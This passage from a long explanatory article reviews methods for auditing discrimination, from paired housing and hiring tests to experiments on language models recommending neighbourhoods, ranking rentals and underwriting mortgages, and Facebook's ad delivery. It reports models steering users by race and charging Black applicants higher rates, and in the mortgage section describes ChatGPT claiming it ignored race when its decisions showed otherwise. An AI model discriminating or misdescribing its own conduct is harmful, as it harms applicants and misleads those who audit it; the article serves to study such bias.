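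If the résumés were also weak by the employers' standards, that wider spread would have helped the Black applicants and hidden some of the discrimination. After Neumark removed the effect of spread, his estimates of the penalty for a Black name ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant, so they do not show that the original figure was too low. But they also provide no evidence that unequal spread created the gap.

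Neumark regards any effect of unequal spread as an artefact of the experiment. Real applicants vary widely in quality, but those in an audit all fall within a narrow range, where a difference in spread can have a large effect.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data. Four studies covered rental housing in Sweden, Spain and the United States, and had found that landlords replied positively to minority applicants 9 to 17 percentage points less often. Those findings held after the correction. In the job studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. This is reassuring for housing tests, although it rests on only four studies.

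### When the tester controls every input

Neumark noticed that under this model, employers who see only a written application should always treat two identical applications the same way, because there is no unmatched part left to vary. To explain why their decisions vary anyway, he had to assume that employers value the unknown qualities differently or make random guesses about them.

A test of software can meet the condition exactly. If the tester supplies every input, two files can be identical except for the signal of race. Unless the model's answers vary randomly, which the next section covers, any difference between them comes from that signal. Heckman and Siegelman's problem then disappears, and a single pair with different answers proves the model responds to the signal. If the answers match in every pair, the test proves only that the model does not respond at the values of x the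 tester tried.

Varying the quality of the files is therefore still worthwhile. A model trained on past decisions might favour one group among weak applicants and the other among strong ones, as in the table of pass rates. This would be a real response to the trait, but a tester who used only strong files would be wrong about which group the model favours among weak applicants.

The problem returns when the model fetches outside records, as tenant-screening systems do. The decision becomes f(x, z, r), where r is whatever the search returned. The tester did not set r and may never see it. Real testers have their own credit files, but an invented applicant may have no file, or the software may attach a stranger's record to the name. The comparison is biased if r is worse on average for one tester's group, and the threshold can still create a gap if r is only more varied for that group.

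The Apple Card dispute of 2019 shows how hard this is to judge from outside. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, described similar experiences. New York's financial regulator investigated and eventually cleared Apple. A husband and wife may look like a well-matched pair, but lenders ordinarily consult each person's own credit file, and the public could not compare those files. An auditor with inside access can compare the records or replace them with identical ones.

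### Can anyone change only race?

The notation f(x, z) implies that a tester can change z without changing x. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann think this reflects a misunderstanding of what race and sex are, which is a separate objection from the practical one that nobody can change an applicant's race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use religion as an example. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and acceptance of the Pope's authority. These beliefs and practices are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, even though many individual Catholics skip Mass. They are not effects of a separate trait of being Catholic, so holding them constant leaves nothing whose effect the researcher could measure.

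Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard causal analysis treats choice of department as a separate step between sex and admission, and counts only the direct effect of sex as discrimination. They reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in this society, so holding that association constant removes part of what is being studied.

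A later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024), examines matching itself. A prosecutor might learn that two people, one Black and one white, were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. Their files match on location, but the prosecutor may find the white person's presence there surprising and the Black person's unremarkable, so matching them in one respect has made them differ in another. Likewise, having no previous arrests may mean something different for a person whose group faces a higher risk of arrest.

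Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that anyone who chooses which features to match has already taken a view on which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and should defend that view openly. They do not conclude that testing is impossible. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) had argued that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act. On this view, a measured effect of race cannot establish discrimination without a moral theory of fair treatment. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the objection to fairness tests based on what a model would have decided if the same person had been of another race.

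Other scholars have tried to say what an audit changes, if not race. Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that it changes the decision-maker's perception of race. Sen and Wasow argued in 2016 that race is a bundle of components, some of which researchers can manipulate. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks both proposals make simple experiments harder to understand. One can interpret Bertrand and Mullainathan's results, for instance, without knowing how many people sat on each hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's race.

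Weinberger's own answer is that the experimenters manipulated a signal by changing the name on a résumé. The change was informative because employers treat names as evidence of race. If callbacks depend on the name, and the names convey nothing else relevant, that is evidence of racial discrimination even if race is a social construction. Weinberger limits the argument to cases in which a person or institution detects someone's race. He sets aside cases that work through proxies, such as redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods.

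For software, Weinberger's reply works well when the tester changes only a name. If the answer changes too, the model is responding to the name, whatever race is. Fair housing and credit law also supplies much of the moral theory that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask for, since it forbids refusing someone because of race. The postcode penalty is harder to deal with because the auditor must decide whether the testers should share a postcode. This is the kind of choice that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe, and an experiment can't settle it. A report that two testers were treated alike therefore means little unless it lists what they had in common.

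### What names signal besides race

Weinberger's condition that names convey nothing else is hard to meet. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several studies in which distinctively Black names led people to make assumptions about social class, and others in which they led to assumptions about criminal records. Names can also suggest foreign birth. One of the rental studies that Neumark and Rich re-examined used Moroccan and Spanish names, and its researchers interpreted the gap as discrimination against immigrants.

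A landlord who ignores a message from someone with a typically Black name may be reacting to race, to a guess about income, or to both. Organisers can reduce the ambiguity by choosing names that suggest similar class backgrounds, as Christensen and his co-authors did using maternal education, or by stating the applicant's job and income so that the landlord has less to guess. But stating a high income might also weaken the racial signal, since people in an experiment by Freeman and colleagues, described by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, were more likely to categorise someone in high-status clothing as white.

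One can also argue for leaving employers' guesses about applicants in the test. Acting on guesses based on race is statistical discrimination, so a test that removes them will understate discrimination. Neumark notes that American employers are not allowed to fill gaps in an application with assumptions based on race. A correspondence test can therefore measure what employment law counts as discrimination without showing whether dislike or guesswork caused it.

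When a model reads applicants' names, an auditor can run the same file under hundreds of names, which makes it easier to tell whether race or class explains a difference in results. If white names that are common in poor families lower the result as much as Black names do, class is the likelier explanation. The auditor can also keep the name the same and state the applicant's race. If a system uses names only to look up records, however, a new name may change the result because it retrieves a different file.

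### One system instead of a market

Auditing software also avoids an old weakness of audits. Correspondence tests without pairs can show that discrimination occurs in a market, but not who is responsible. Vecchione and colleagues quote Cherry and Bendick's phrase for this, "villainy without villains". An audit of a scoring model tests one identifiable system, so it is clear where to direct a complaint about the result.

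HUD needed trained testers and a national organisation to complete about 8,000 tests in 2012, whereas an auditor who can query a model directly could run that many files with a short program. Written files also remove the need to standardise testers' behaviour. In the hiring audits that Heckman and Siegelman criticised, trainers told the testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States", and the two economists worried that testers might unconsciously behave in ways that produced the expected result.

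The auditor still has to test the system as people use it. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had used an 80% confidence threshold, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The group replied that 80% was the default. Tenant-screening products can also have settings that landlords choose, so a test at the vendor's recommended settings may reveal little about the settings a landlord used when rejecting a particular applicant.

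## Experiments on language models that vary the applicant's race

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually choose each word or part of a word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. A single pair of matched applicants who get different answers therefore doesn't prove that race affected the decision. If a model approves 70% of identical files, whatever the applicant's race, it will approve one applicant and refuse the other in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

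The remedy is repetition. A researcher writes one request, makes copies that differ only in a cue to the applicant's identity, such as a stated race or a name, and sends each copy many times in separate conversations. The researcher then compares the average answers. If each copy goes out m times, the margin of error on the gap between two approval rates near p is about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / m)

For the model above, that is 28 percentage points with 20 repeats, 13 with 100 and 4 with 1,000.

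Researchers can also send a model the same request twice to learn how often it treats the same person differently. Housing researchers needed a third tester to measure this, and could rarely afford one. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues ranked invented résumés for five jobs, adding signals of sex, age, disability and other traits, and kept a neutral version as a control. Two of their nine measures raised borderline warnings, and one of those warnings concerned the neutral version, so a similar warning about any other version would be weak evidence of bias.

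Repeating requests can't make up for having too narrow a set of them, because a thousand answers to one renter's question reveal very little about how a model treats other renters. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) therefore uses the number of renter profiles, not the number of answers, as the sample size. To test a gap, Lo randomly swaps the identity labels within each profile 10,000 times and checks how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. This uses the same coin-toss logic as McNemar's test, but it also works for rents and commuting times. Lo also corrects for the number of comparisons, since 48 tests at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms even if identity made no difference.

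### Open questions about where to live

Later housing experiments build on *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024), which sent OpenAI's GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting or buying in the ten largest American cities where minorities together make up most of the population. In the basic prompt, a user mentions their race, says which city they are moving to and asks which neighbourhood to live in. Other prompts varied sexuality, gender, family status and source of income.

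The researchers compared the suggested neighbourhoods using an opportunity index that combines seven census measures, including income, poverty, unemployment and home ownership. They expressed each measure as the number of standard deviations an area is above or below the average, and reversed the sign for measures of disadvantage such as poverty.

GPT-4 steered Black and white users towards areas where their own group was the majority, especially in more segregated cities. It also steered minority home seekers, and often people with housing vouchers, towards areas with lower opportunity scores. When a prompt didn't mention race, the answers resembled those for white users, which the researchers call default whiteness. People of Color in Tech (2024) describes an earlier round of 1,152 prompts, in which GPT-4 suggested mostly Black, lower-income neighbourhoods to a Black woman moving to New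 York, and richer, mostly white ones to white users.

Default whiteness affects the choice of control. A researcher who compared white users only with users of unstated race would have found very little difference and might have concluded that GPT-4 ignored race.

The users in these prompts state their race when asking where to live, which testers who visit an estate agent never do. Stating it can seem like a request for neighbours of the same race, but the users did not ask for such neighbours, and an agent who assumed that they wanted them would be steering.

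The National Fair Housing Alliance, whose testers visited lenders in the 1990s, has since tested language models. Its study, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared seven: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2. All were older models by the time the study appeared in June 2026. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced local estate agent and suggest five zip codes for a Black, Hispanic or white homebuyer, or for one whose race it did not mention.

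The shortest prompt gave no other information about the buyer's needs. A second version added one of four sets of preferences, such as a family wanting a quiet area with good schools or a buyer wanting to stay within budget and commute 30 minutes or less. A third version also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. The researchers ran every combination 20 times in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, which produced 2,880 answers from each model and 20,160 in all.

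For each group of buyers, the researchers calculated how often a model recommended each zip code and correlated this with the share of residents who belonged to the buyer's group. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the higher this share was, the more often the model recommended the zip code. A correlation of −1 would mean the reverse, and zero would mean no pattern. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant correlation. The first entry in each cell is for prompts that gave only race, and the second is for prompts that added a preference.

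| City | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | White buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1 towards own group; 2 towards | 1 towards; 1 towards | 2 towards; 1 towards and 1 away |
| Houston | 1 towards; 2 away | 1 away; 3 away | 1 towards; 4 towards |
| Los Angeles | 3 towards; 2 towards | 2 towards; none | 2 towards; 2 towards |
| New York | 1 towards; 2 towards | 2 towards; 2 away | 1 towards; 3 towards |

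The effect of adding a preference varied by city. In Chicago, the model still steered Black buyers toward zip codes with a larger share of Black residents, but in Houston the added preference reversed that pattern. Telling the model to infer the buyer's priorities often weakened the pattern for Black buyers and had no consistent effect for white buyers. Samad and colleagues conclude that steering depends on how a model interprets a particular buyer's wishes in a given city, and that results from one market may not hold in another.

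That conclusion is plausible, but the individual correlations are less reliable than the overall pattern. The three versions of the prompt produced up to 252 correlations, and 63 were significant, when chance would produce about 13. Of the 63 significant correlations, 50 pointed towards the buyer's own group. However, the researchers report no correction for multiple comparisons, so any single result that barely passed the 5% test could be a false alarm. The highest correlation, 0.90 for Mistral's advice to Black buyers in Los Angeles, has a p-value that implies it was calculated from only about eight zip codes.

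Part of the increase in steering when preferences were added may also come from the larger sample. With four sets of preferences, each model gave four times as many answers, and these seem to have covered more zip codes, so weaker correlations could reach statistical significance.

A correlation for one group does not measure a paired difference either. If a model recommends mostly white areas to everyone, the correlation for white buyers will be high even though race made no difference. Something like this happened in Houston, where the prompts that asked for inferred priorities also sent Black and Hispanic buyers towards whiter zip codes.

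The Chicago results for families are closer to a real paired test because every family wanted the same four-bedroom house in a quiet, safe area with good schools, nearby parks and a sense of community. GPT-4o and Claude directed the Black families to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many with low opportunity scores. White and Hispanic families, and those whose race the prompt left out, mainly got North Side zip codes. By contrast, the models generally did not steer the buyer with a budget and a commuting limit outside Houston.

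### Choosing from a list

A housing platform would usually have a model pick from homes that are for sale or rent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by adding a list of 20 neighbourhoods to the basic prompt from 2024 and asking 16 models to choose five. It used the same ten cities, stated the user's race as Black or white, and ran each set of prompts five times.

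Fifteen of the models clearly steered Black users toward areas with lower opportunity scores. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest gap, at 3.21 points. Spread over the seven census measures, that is nearly half a standard deviation on each. Only the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, had a gap of about zero. Within a model family, larger models tended to steer more, possibly because they had learned more about each neighbourhood.

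Jung and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire on racial attitudes. The models whose answers looked least prejudiced tended to steer the most, so a questionnaire like this is a poor substitute for testing how a model behaves.

Lo's experiment gave the models individual homes to choose from. Each of 150 invented renters in New York had a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, Lo assembled 120 real listings, of which 40 met all three requirements and 80 narrowly failed one, and asked the model for its top five. The request, the listings and their order stayed the same while the identity cue changed. In different versions, the renter gave no name, gave a typically white name, gave a typically Black name, or mentioned a voucher that covered part of the rent.

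The models were much newer than those in the earlier studies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna received 5,400 requests, with three versions of the instructions and three repeats of each. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received 720 each, covering 60 of the renters. Further runs on other questions brought the total to 9,945 requests.

Lo checked whether identity affected the rent and commute of the recommended homes, how often they broke the renter's requirements, and how often the list contained a home that was better on every count. Of 48 comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. With the simplest instructions, the homes Luna recommended had rents, relative to a benchmark, that were $5 a month higher under a white name than with no name, and $8 higher under a Black name. Repeating the same request produced much larger differences. No model refused to help or replaced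 its recommendations with a statement about fair housing.

A null result is only as good as the smallest effect that the study could have detected. Lo says that a rent difference above about $350 a month would very likely have shown up, but that one of $50 would not. This seems too pessimistic. When Lo repeated a request, the rent figure varied with a standard deviation of about $190. If the effect of identity is similar for every renter, the average gap over 150 renters, with three repeats in each condition, has a standard error of

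190 × √(2/3) / √150 ≈ $13

The margin of error is then about $25 either way, and Lo's p-values imply nearly the same margin. The $350 figure probably describes how much the gap varies between individual renters. For this model and these listings, the evidence that names made little difference to rent is stronger than Lo suggests.

Luna's answers were unusable for 4.7% of the requests without a name but only 2.4% of those with a Black name. These missing answers could conceal a rent difference of up to about $140 a month. The Black names also suggested lower maternal education than the white names did, but that would normally widen a gap, so it makes the lack of one more convincing.

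Lo also looked for steering by comparing the income, rents and racial make-up of the areas around the recommended homes. None of the 105 comparisons was statistically significant. With the simplest instructions, Luna's typical recommendation was in an area where 4.7% of residents were Black, whether the applicant had a white or a Black name. But the listings came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the rental market. Median household income in the recommended areas was about $158,000, compared with $82,000 in the typical New York census tract, so the models had little opportunity to steer anyone towards a poor neighbourhood.

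The only significant difference among the 48 was that Claude's recommendations were $27.60 a month cheaper, relative to the benchmark, when a renter mentioned a voucher. This may simply be useful to someone whose voucher covers only part of the rent. Lo doesn't count it as bias, because a rule set before the experiment excluded any effect smaller than the variation in the model's answers to repeated requests. That is too strict as a general rule, because a large enough sample can measure the effect of identity even when chance affects individual answers far more. HUD's national audits relied on such samples.

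Luna gave all the renters equally poor advice on price. Even when Lo told it that rent mattered most, the homes it recommended cost an average of $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable homes on the list. Paired tests miss faults like this because they measure only differences in how renters are treated.

### Why the results differ

These experiments don't contradict each other, because they asked different models to do different things.

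| Study | Models | Cue to race | What the model chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Stated | Any neighbourhood | Steering |
| Samad and colleagues | Seven older models | Stated | Any five zip codes | Steering that varied with city and preference |
| Jung and colleagues | 16 models available by 2025 | Stated | Five of 20 neighbourhoods | Steering by 15 models |
| Lo | Three newer models | Name | Five of 120 listings | No significant difference by name |

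Lo suggests that steering may happen when a model decides where to look, since a fixed list removes that decision. But most of the models in the 2025 experiment also chose from a fixed list, and they still steered. The contents of the list may matter more. A model given only neighbourhood names has to rely on what its training data associated with those places and with the user's race. Lo's models could compare rents, bedrooms and commuting times with stated requirements. In the four-city study, the buyer with a budget and a commuting limit also experienced little steering, which fits this explanation.

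The studies also signaled race differently. Samad and colleagues stated it explicitly, while Lo used names, which hint at race but may not affect a model's answer to a question about rent. Samad and colleagues acknowledge that stating race in the prompt was unrealistic, and that models are more likely to pick up a real user's race from indirect clues or stored information about that user. Names are closer to ordinary use, but Lo's results don't show what the same models would do if a renter stated her race.

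The newer models may also have had better training. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to reduce steering, since larger models steered more in the 2025 experiment, but developers may have worked on this problem directly. None of these four studies asked the newer models the open question, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the model, the cue or the task.

Lo proposes an experiment to isolate the effect of the task. A model would receive the same renters and the same cues in three versions: with a fixed list, with a list it retrieves itself, and with an open question about where to live. Running each version once with names and again with stated race would also isolate the effect of the cue. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since all of Lo's model calls cost $57 in total.

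### Loan files

Lending experiments can go further than the field tests did, because the researcher can submit a complete file and get a decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real American loan applications from 2022 and asked models whether to approve each one and at what interest rate. The prompt described a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage on a single-family home and gave the real application's state, loan amount, property value, income and debt-to-income ratio. They added a race and a credit score for each applicant, and varied both.

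The researchers gave the model each application with every combination of race and score, so they could compare decisions on the same loan. Starting from real applications also avoids a problem that Yashwant and colleagues point out in hiring tests. If a language model writes the test files, it may change how qualified an applicant seems when it adds the protected trait.

The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Among applicants with average credit scores, it recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for white applicants with identical files. Among those with low scores, the gap was 13.3 points. It also recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, by 0.35 percentage points at average scores and 0.47 at low ones. On a $300,000 loan at about 6.5%, an extra 0.35 points costs roughly $70 a month.

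The disparity was also larger for applicants who had more debt relative to their income or wanted to borrow a larger share of the property's value. HUD's 2012 testers never posed as risky applicants like these.

A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The 120-point figure is so large partly because credit scores had a modest effect on approvals, with each additional 100 points raising the chance of approval by roughly seven percentage points. Hispanic applicants also fared worse than white applicants, but by less than Black applicants did. Older applicants fared worse than younger ones. The researchers found no strong evidence of a difference between men and women or between white and Asian applicants. Every model they tested showed some racial bias,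 but its size and pattern varied.

They then added an instruction to "use no bias" and left the applicant's race in the file. The racial gap in approvals disappeared, both on average and across credit scores. The average gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. This is a surprisingly large improvement for such a small change, but an auditor who looked only at approvals would have missed that Black applicants were still charged higher rates on average.

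Before the experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would discriminate when assessing loans. It replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics. Like the answers to the questionnaire on racial attitudes, this reply did not predict how the model treated actual applications.

GPT-4 Turbo's decisions matched those of the real lenders on 92.3% of applications, even though it had much less information than they did. This suggests the task was reasonably realistic, but it doesn't mean that lenders would produce the same racial gaps. Lenders are not allowed to use race in underwriting, and Bowen and colleagues think they are unlikely to show it to a model on purpose. The experiment does show that these models responded to race when it was in the file. A model could still respond to proxies for race if the race field were removed, but this would need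 a separate test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about newer models.

### From the model to the product

Most commercial models are available through a programming interface, which lets other software send them requests directly. Researchers like it because they can keep the prompt and model version constant and collect thousands of answers cheaply. A renter or borrower instead uses a product in which the model may be only one part. The company that runs the product may add hidden instructions, retrieve listings or credit records, filter certain questions and apply fixed rules to the model's answer.

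These additions can change the result. A short instruction removed GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals, and a lender's own instructions might also remove a gap or create one. In the Houston prompts, a few sentences about what the buyer wanted reversed the direction of steering. A product might also retrieve different listings for different users before the model receives any. Testing a model through its interface therefore doesn't establish whether products built on it discriminate, though finding discrimination there is a good reason to examine them.

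Testing the product directly shows what users get, but if a cheap apartment is missing from one person's results, an outsider can't tell whether the search failed to retrieve it or the model ranked it too low. The listings may also change before anyone repeats the test. Lo planned a small trial on ChatGPT with web search, the search assistant Perplexity and Google's Gemini app, but did not run it.

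The company that operates the product could do both. It has the hidden instructions and the retrieved records, so it could change one applicant's race or name and run the whole process again. An outsider with access to the same model could rerun only the model, without those instructions and records.

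## Outside tests of systems in use

Matching is the hard part of testing a finished product from outside. A fair housing group can choose which two people to send to a leasing office, but someone testing a website has to guess which facts about a visitor affect the result, then find a way to change one of them and keep the rest the same.

Outsiders have mostly studied systems that anyone can use. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms that the public deals with directly. Of these, 25 examined search, 12 advertising and 8 recommendations. Twenty-one of the 62 looked for discrimination. Bandy thought auditors had made too little use of companies' code, even though some influential algorithms are open to inspection.

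### Automated home seekers

The closest online equivalent of a correspondence test uses a "sock puppet", a program that visits websites while posing as a person. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) built browser profiles to resemble users of a particular race, gender or combination of the two. A new profile has no history, so the program first builds one that fits the intended group, a step the researchers call training. They also explain how to check that training has worked, because if websites don't associate the profiles with any group, the test will miss discrimination.

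They ran two audits with these profiles. In the first, the program collected the advertisements that each profile received on several sites, and the researchers compared how many were for housing and what those housing advertisements offered. In the second, the program searched major property sites and recorded the order of the recommended homes. For each search, it saved the location entered and the location, price and number of rooms of the top listings. Karahalios (2020), who published the data, reports that they were collected from 7 December 2018 to 19 March 2019.

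The number and type of housing advertisements varied with the profile's race, and the recommended properties varied with its gender. In an earlier thesis on the project, Asplund (2019) says the project looked for indirect discrimination, meaning a correlation between a user's protected traits and what a site shows that user, even if the site has no data on those traits or doesn't explicitly use them.

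A paired test applies a stricter standard than that. A name on an email may hint at class as well as race, but a browsing history can also reveal age, income, hobbies and plans to move. If the profile trained as a Black user also looks younger, its advertisements may differ because of age. Researchers could reduce this problem by training several profiles for each group on different sets of websites. Running two identically trained profiles at the same moment would also show how much the results vary by chance, which matters because advertisements can change from one page load to the next.

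Testers also have difficulty telling who caused a difference between the advertisements shown to the two profiles. A landlord may have chosen a narrow audience, the advertising platform may have predicted that one profile was more likely to click, or another advertiser may have outbid the landlord for the other profile. The browser records only the winning advertisement. A difference in the order of listings on a property site is easier to trace, since one company usually controls the order.

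Auditors can also study real users instead of inventing them. Vecchione and colleagues describe a project by The Markup, a news organisation, in which a panel of volunteers installed a custom browser that tracked data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Because volunteers have real browsing histories, auditors don't have to guess what a Black home seeker's browsing looks like. But volunteers differ from one another in many ways, and researchers cannot vary one trait while holding the others constant.

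### Buying advertisements to see who gets them

On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. It runs an automatic auction for each available ad slot. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also estimates how well each ad performs with users in general and predicts how interesting the particular user will find it. An ad can therefore reach a lopsided audience even when the advertiser targeted everyone.

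Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested how Facebook delivers advertisements. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements and used the statistics that Facebook gives every advertiser. In the main experiments, they ran several advertisements at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, and changed only the content. The advertisements faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference in who saw them, beyond chance, had to come from how Facebook handled the content.

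Facebook reported viewers' gender and region but not their race, so the researchers used region as a stand-in for race. Using North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race, they uploaded an audience of 400,000 white voters from around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen the advertisement, that person was almost certainly one of the Black voters. The researchers could not classify the deliveries to people outside the chosen regions, which were about 10% of the total.

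Region could still be the cause of a difference. The researchers therefore made a second audience with the races reversed, so that the Charlotte voters were white and the Raleigh voters Black, and ran each housing advertisement with both audiences. If people in Charlotte are keener on luxury rentals, whatever their race, an advertisement for one might reach a 60% Black audience in the first run and a 40% Black audience in the second. The average is 50%, so the effect of region cancels out. If the figures were 70% and 50%, the average would be 60%, and region could not explain the extra ten points.

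An advertisement's budget affected who saw it. With identical content, the audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. This fits the theory that advertisers bid more for women's attention and that advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to reach them. An auditor who compared campaigns with different budgets might mistake this for an effect of the content.

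An advertisement's picture affected who saw it much more than its headline or text did. An advertisement about bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 75% male, and one about cosmetics went to an audience that was over 90% female, although neither was targeted by gender. When the researchers removed the headline, text and picture and left only the web link, the audiences were 48% male for bodybuilding and 40% male for cosmetics. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back nearly the whole gap.

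Facebook may show an advertisement to more men or more women because it learns from users' clicks. Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by making stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the image file still contained the picture. If only users' reactions mattered, all the squares should have reached similar audiences. But when the advertisements targeted all American users, the squares containing "male" pictures reached an audience about 60% male, and those containing "female" pictures reached one about 45% male. This result, obtained without inside access to Facebook's software, suggests that the software classified the pictures and predicted who would want them.

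The researchers then ran advertisements for real job listings and homes. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black. The housing advertisements offered homes to rent or buy, at the cheap or luxury end of the market. Their audience was about 27% white for luxury rentals and about 49% white for cheap houses to buy.

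Ali and colleagues count a skew only when two advertisements with the same target audience, run at the same time, reach different groups. The audience they uploaded was half white, but even a neutral advertisement that just linked to Google reached an audience that was more than 70% Black, perhaps because more of the Black voters had Facebook accounts or because they were online more during the test. The high share of Black users who saw the luxury rentals therefore doesn't by itself show that Facebook steered those advertisements towards them. Compared with the neutral advertisement's audience, the audience for the luxury rentals looks ordinary, and the audience for the cheap houses for sale was unusually white.

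Ali and colleagues presented two advertisements to one population, whereas a housing test presents two people to one agent. They could show that delivery differed by race, but not what any one user saw or whether two users who differed only in race would have seen the same advertisements. The housing advertisements also differed in price and in whether the home was for rent or sale, so differences in what people were looking for may explain part of the gap. Advertising two similar apartments at the same rent, with different pictures or wording, would be a better-controlled test. For job advertisements, an auditor can pair two positions that require the same qualifications.

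In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, Sehgal and Svirsky (2024) ran advertisements in Brazil and the United States with pictures of light-skinned and dark-skinned models. An advertiser would have had to spend $1,159 on pictures of darker-skinned models to get as much engagement as $1,000 bought with lighter-skinned ones. When the two kinds of picture shared a budget, the platform's automatic tool spent about 64% of it on the lighter-skinned models. A 16% difference in cost thus led to a spending ratio of nearly 1.8 to 1, which suggests that the software amplified the viewers' bias.

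### The Meta settlement

When the 2019 study appeared, HUD had already accused Facebook of housing discrimination, and Facebook had replied that the agency had no evidence about its delivery system. The study provided some evidence and also showed a weakness in an earlier remedy. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook had just stopped housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting people by age, gender or zip code. These limits do not apply to delivery, and Ali and colleagues pointed out that they could increase delivery's effects, because an advertiser with a broader audience leaves more of the choice of who sees the ad to Facebook.

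After HUD's investigation, the Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to determine who received housing advertisements. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. For housing advertisements, it stopped using a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

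Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, gives Meta's account of how the system works. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system estimates the mix of sexes and races among them and compares it with the mix in the eligible audience, meaning everyone the advertiser's choices allow. It then adjusts delivery to narrow the difference by changing how Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf, and repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

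The size of the difference, or variance, is roughly the share of the audience that would have to change groups for the two mixes to match. If eᵢ is a group's share of the eligible audience and aᵢ its share of the actual audience, and all moves between groups count equally, then

variance = ½ × Σ |eᵢ − aᵢ|

The Justice Department's January 2023 announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, set targets for the end of that year. The targets limited variance, the difference between a group's share of the eligible audience for an advertisement and its share of the actual audience. If the eligible audience is 50% female and the actual audience is 58% female, the variance is 8%. For the great majority of housing advertisements, Meta had to reduce the variance to 10% or less in 91.7% of cases for sex and 81.0% of cases for estimated race. Nearly one in five of these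 advertisements could therefore exceed the limit for race.

The eligible audience also needs a definition. Meta's comparison weights each group by how many advertisements it saw over the previous 30 days, so a group that spends more time on Facebook counts for more. This deals with the problem found with the neutral advertisement in 2019. By this standard, the advertisements for cheap houses for sale might have exceeded the limit, while a simple comparison with the voter list, which was half white, would have flagged those for luxury rentals.

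Meta does not ask users for their race, so it estimates race from surnames and from census figures for the places where people live. Mistakes in these estimates tend to hide differences. Suppose there are two groups and the method puts a fraction m of each into the wrong one. If the true share of white viewers is s, the measured share is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)m = m + s(1 − 2m)

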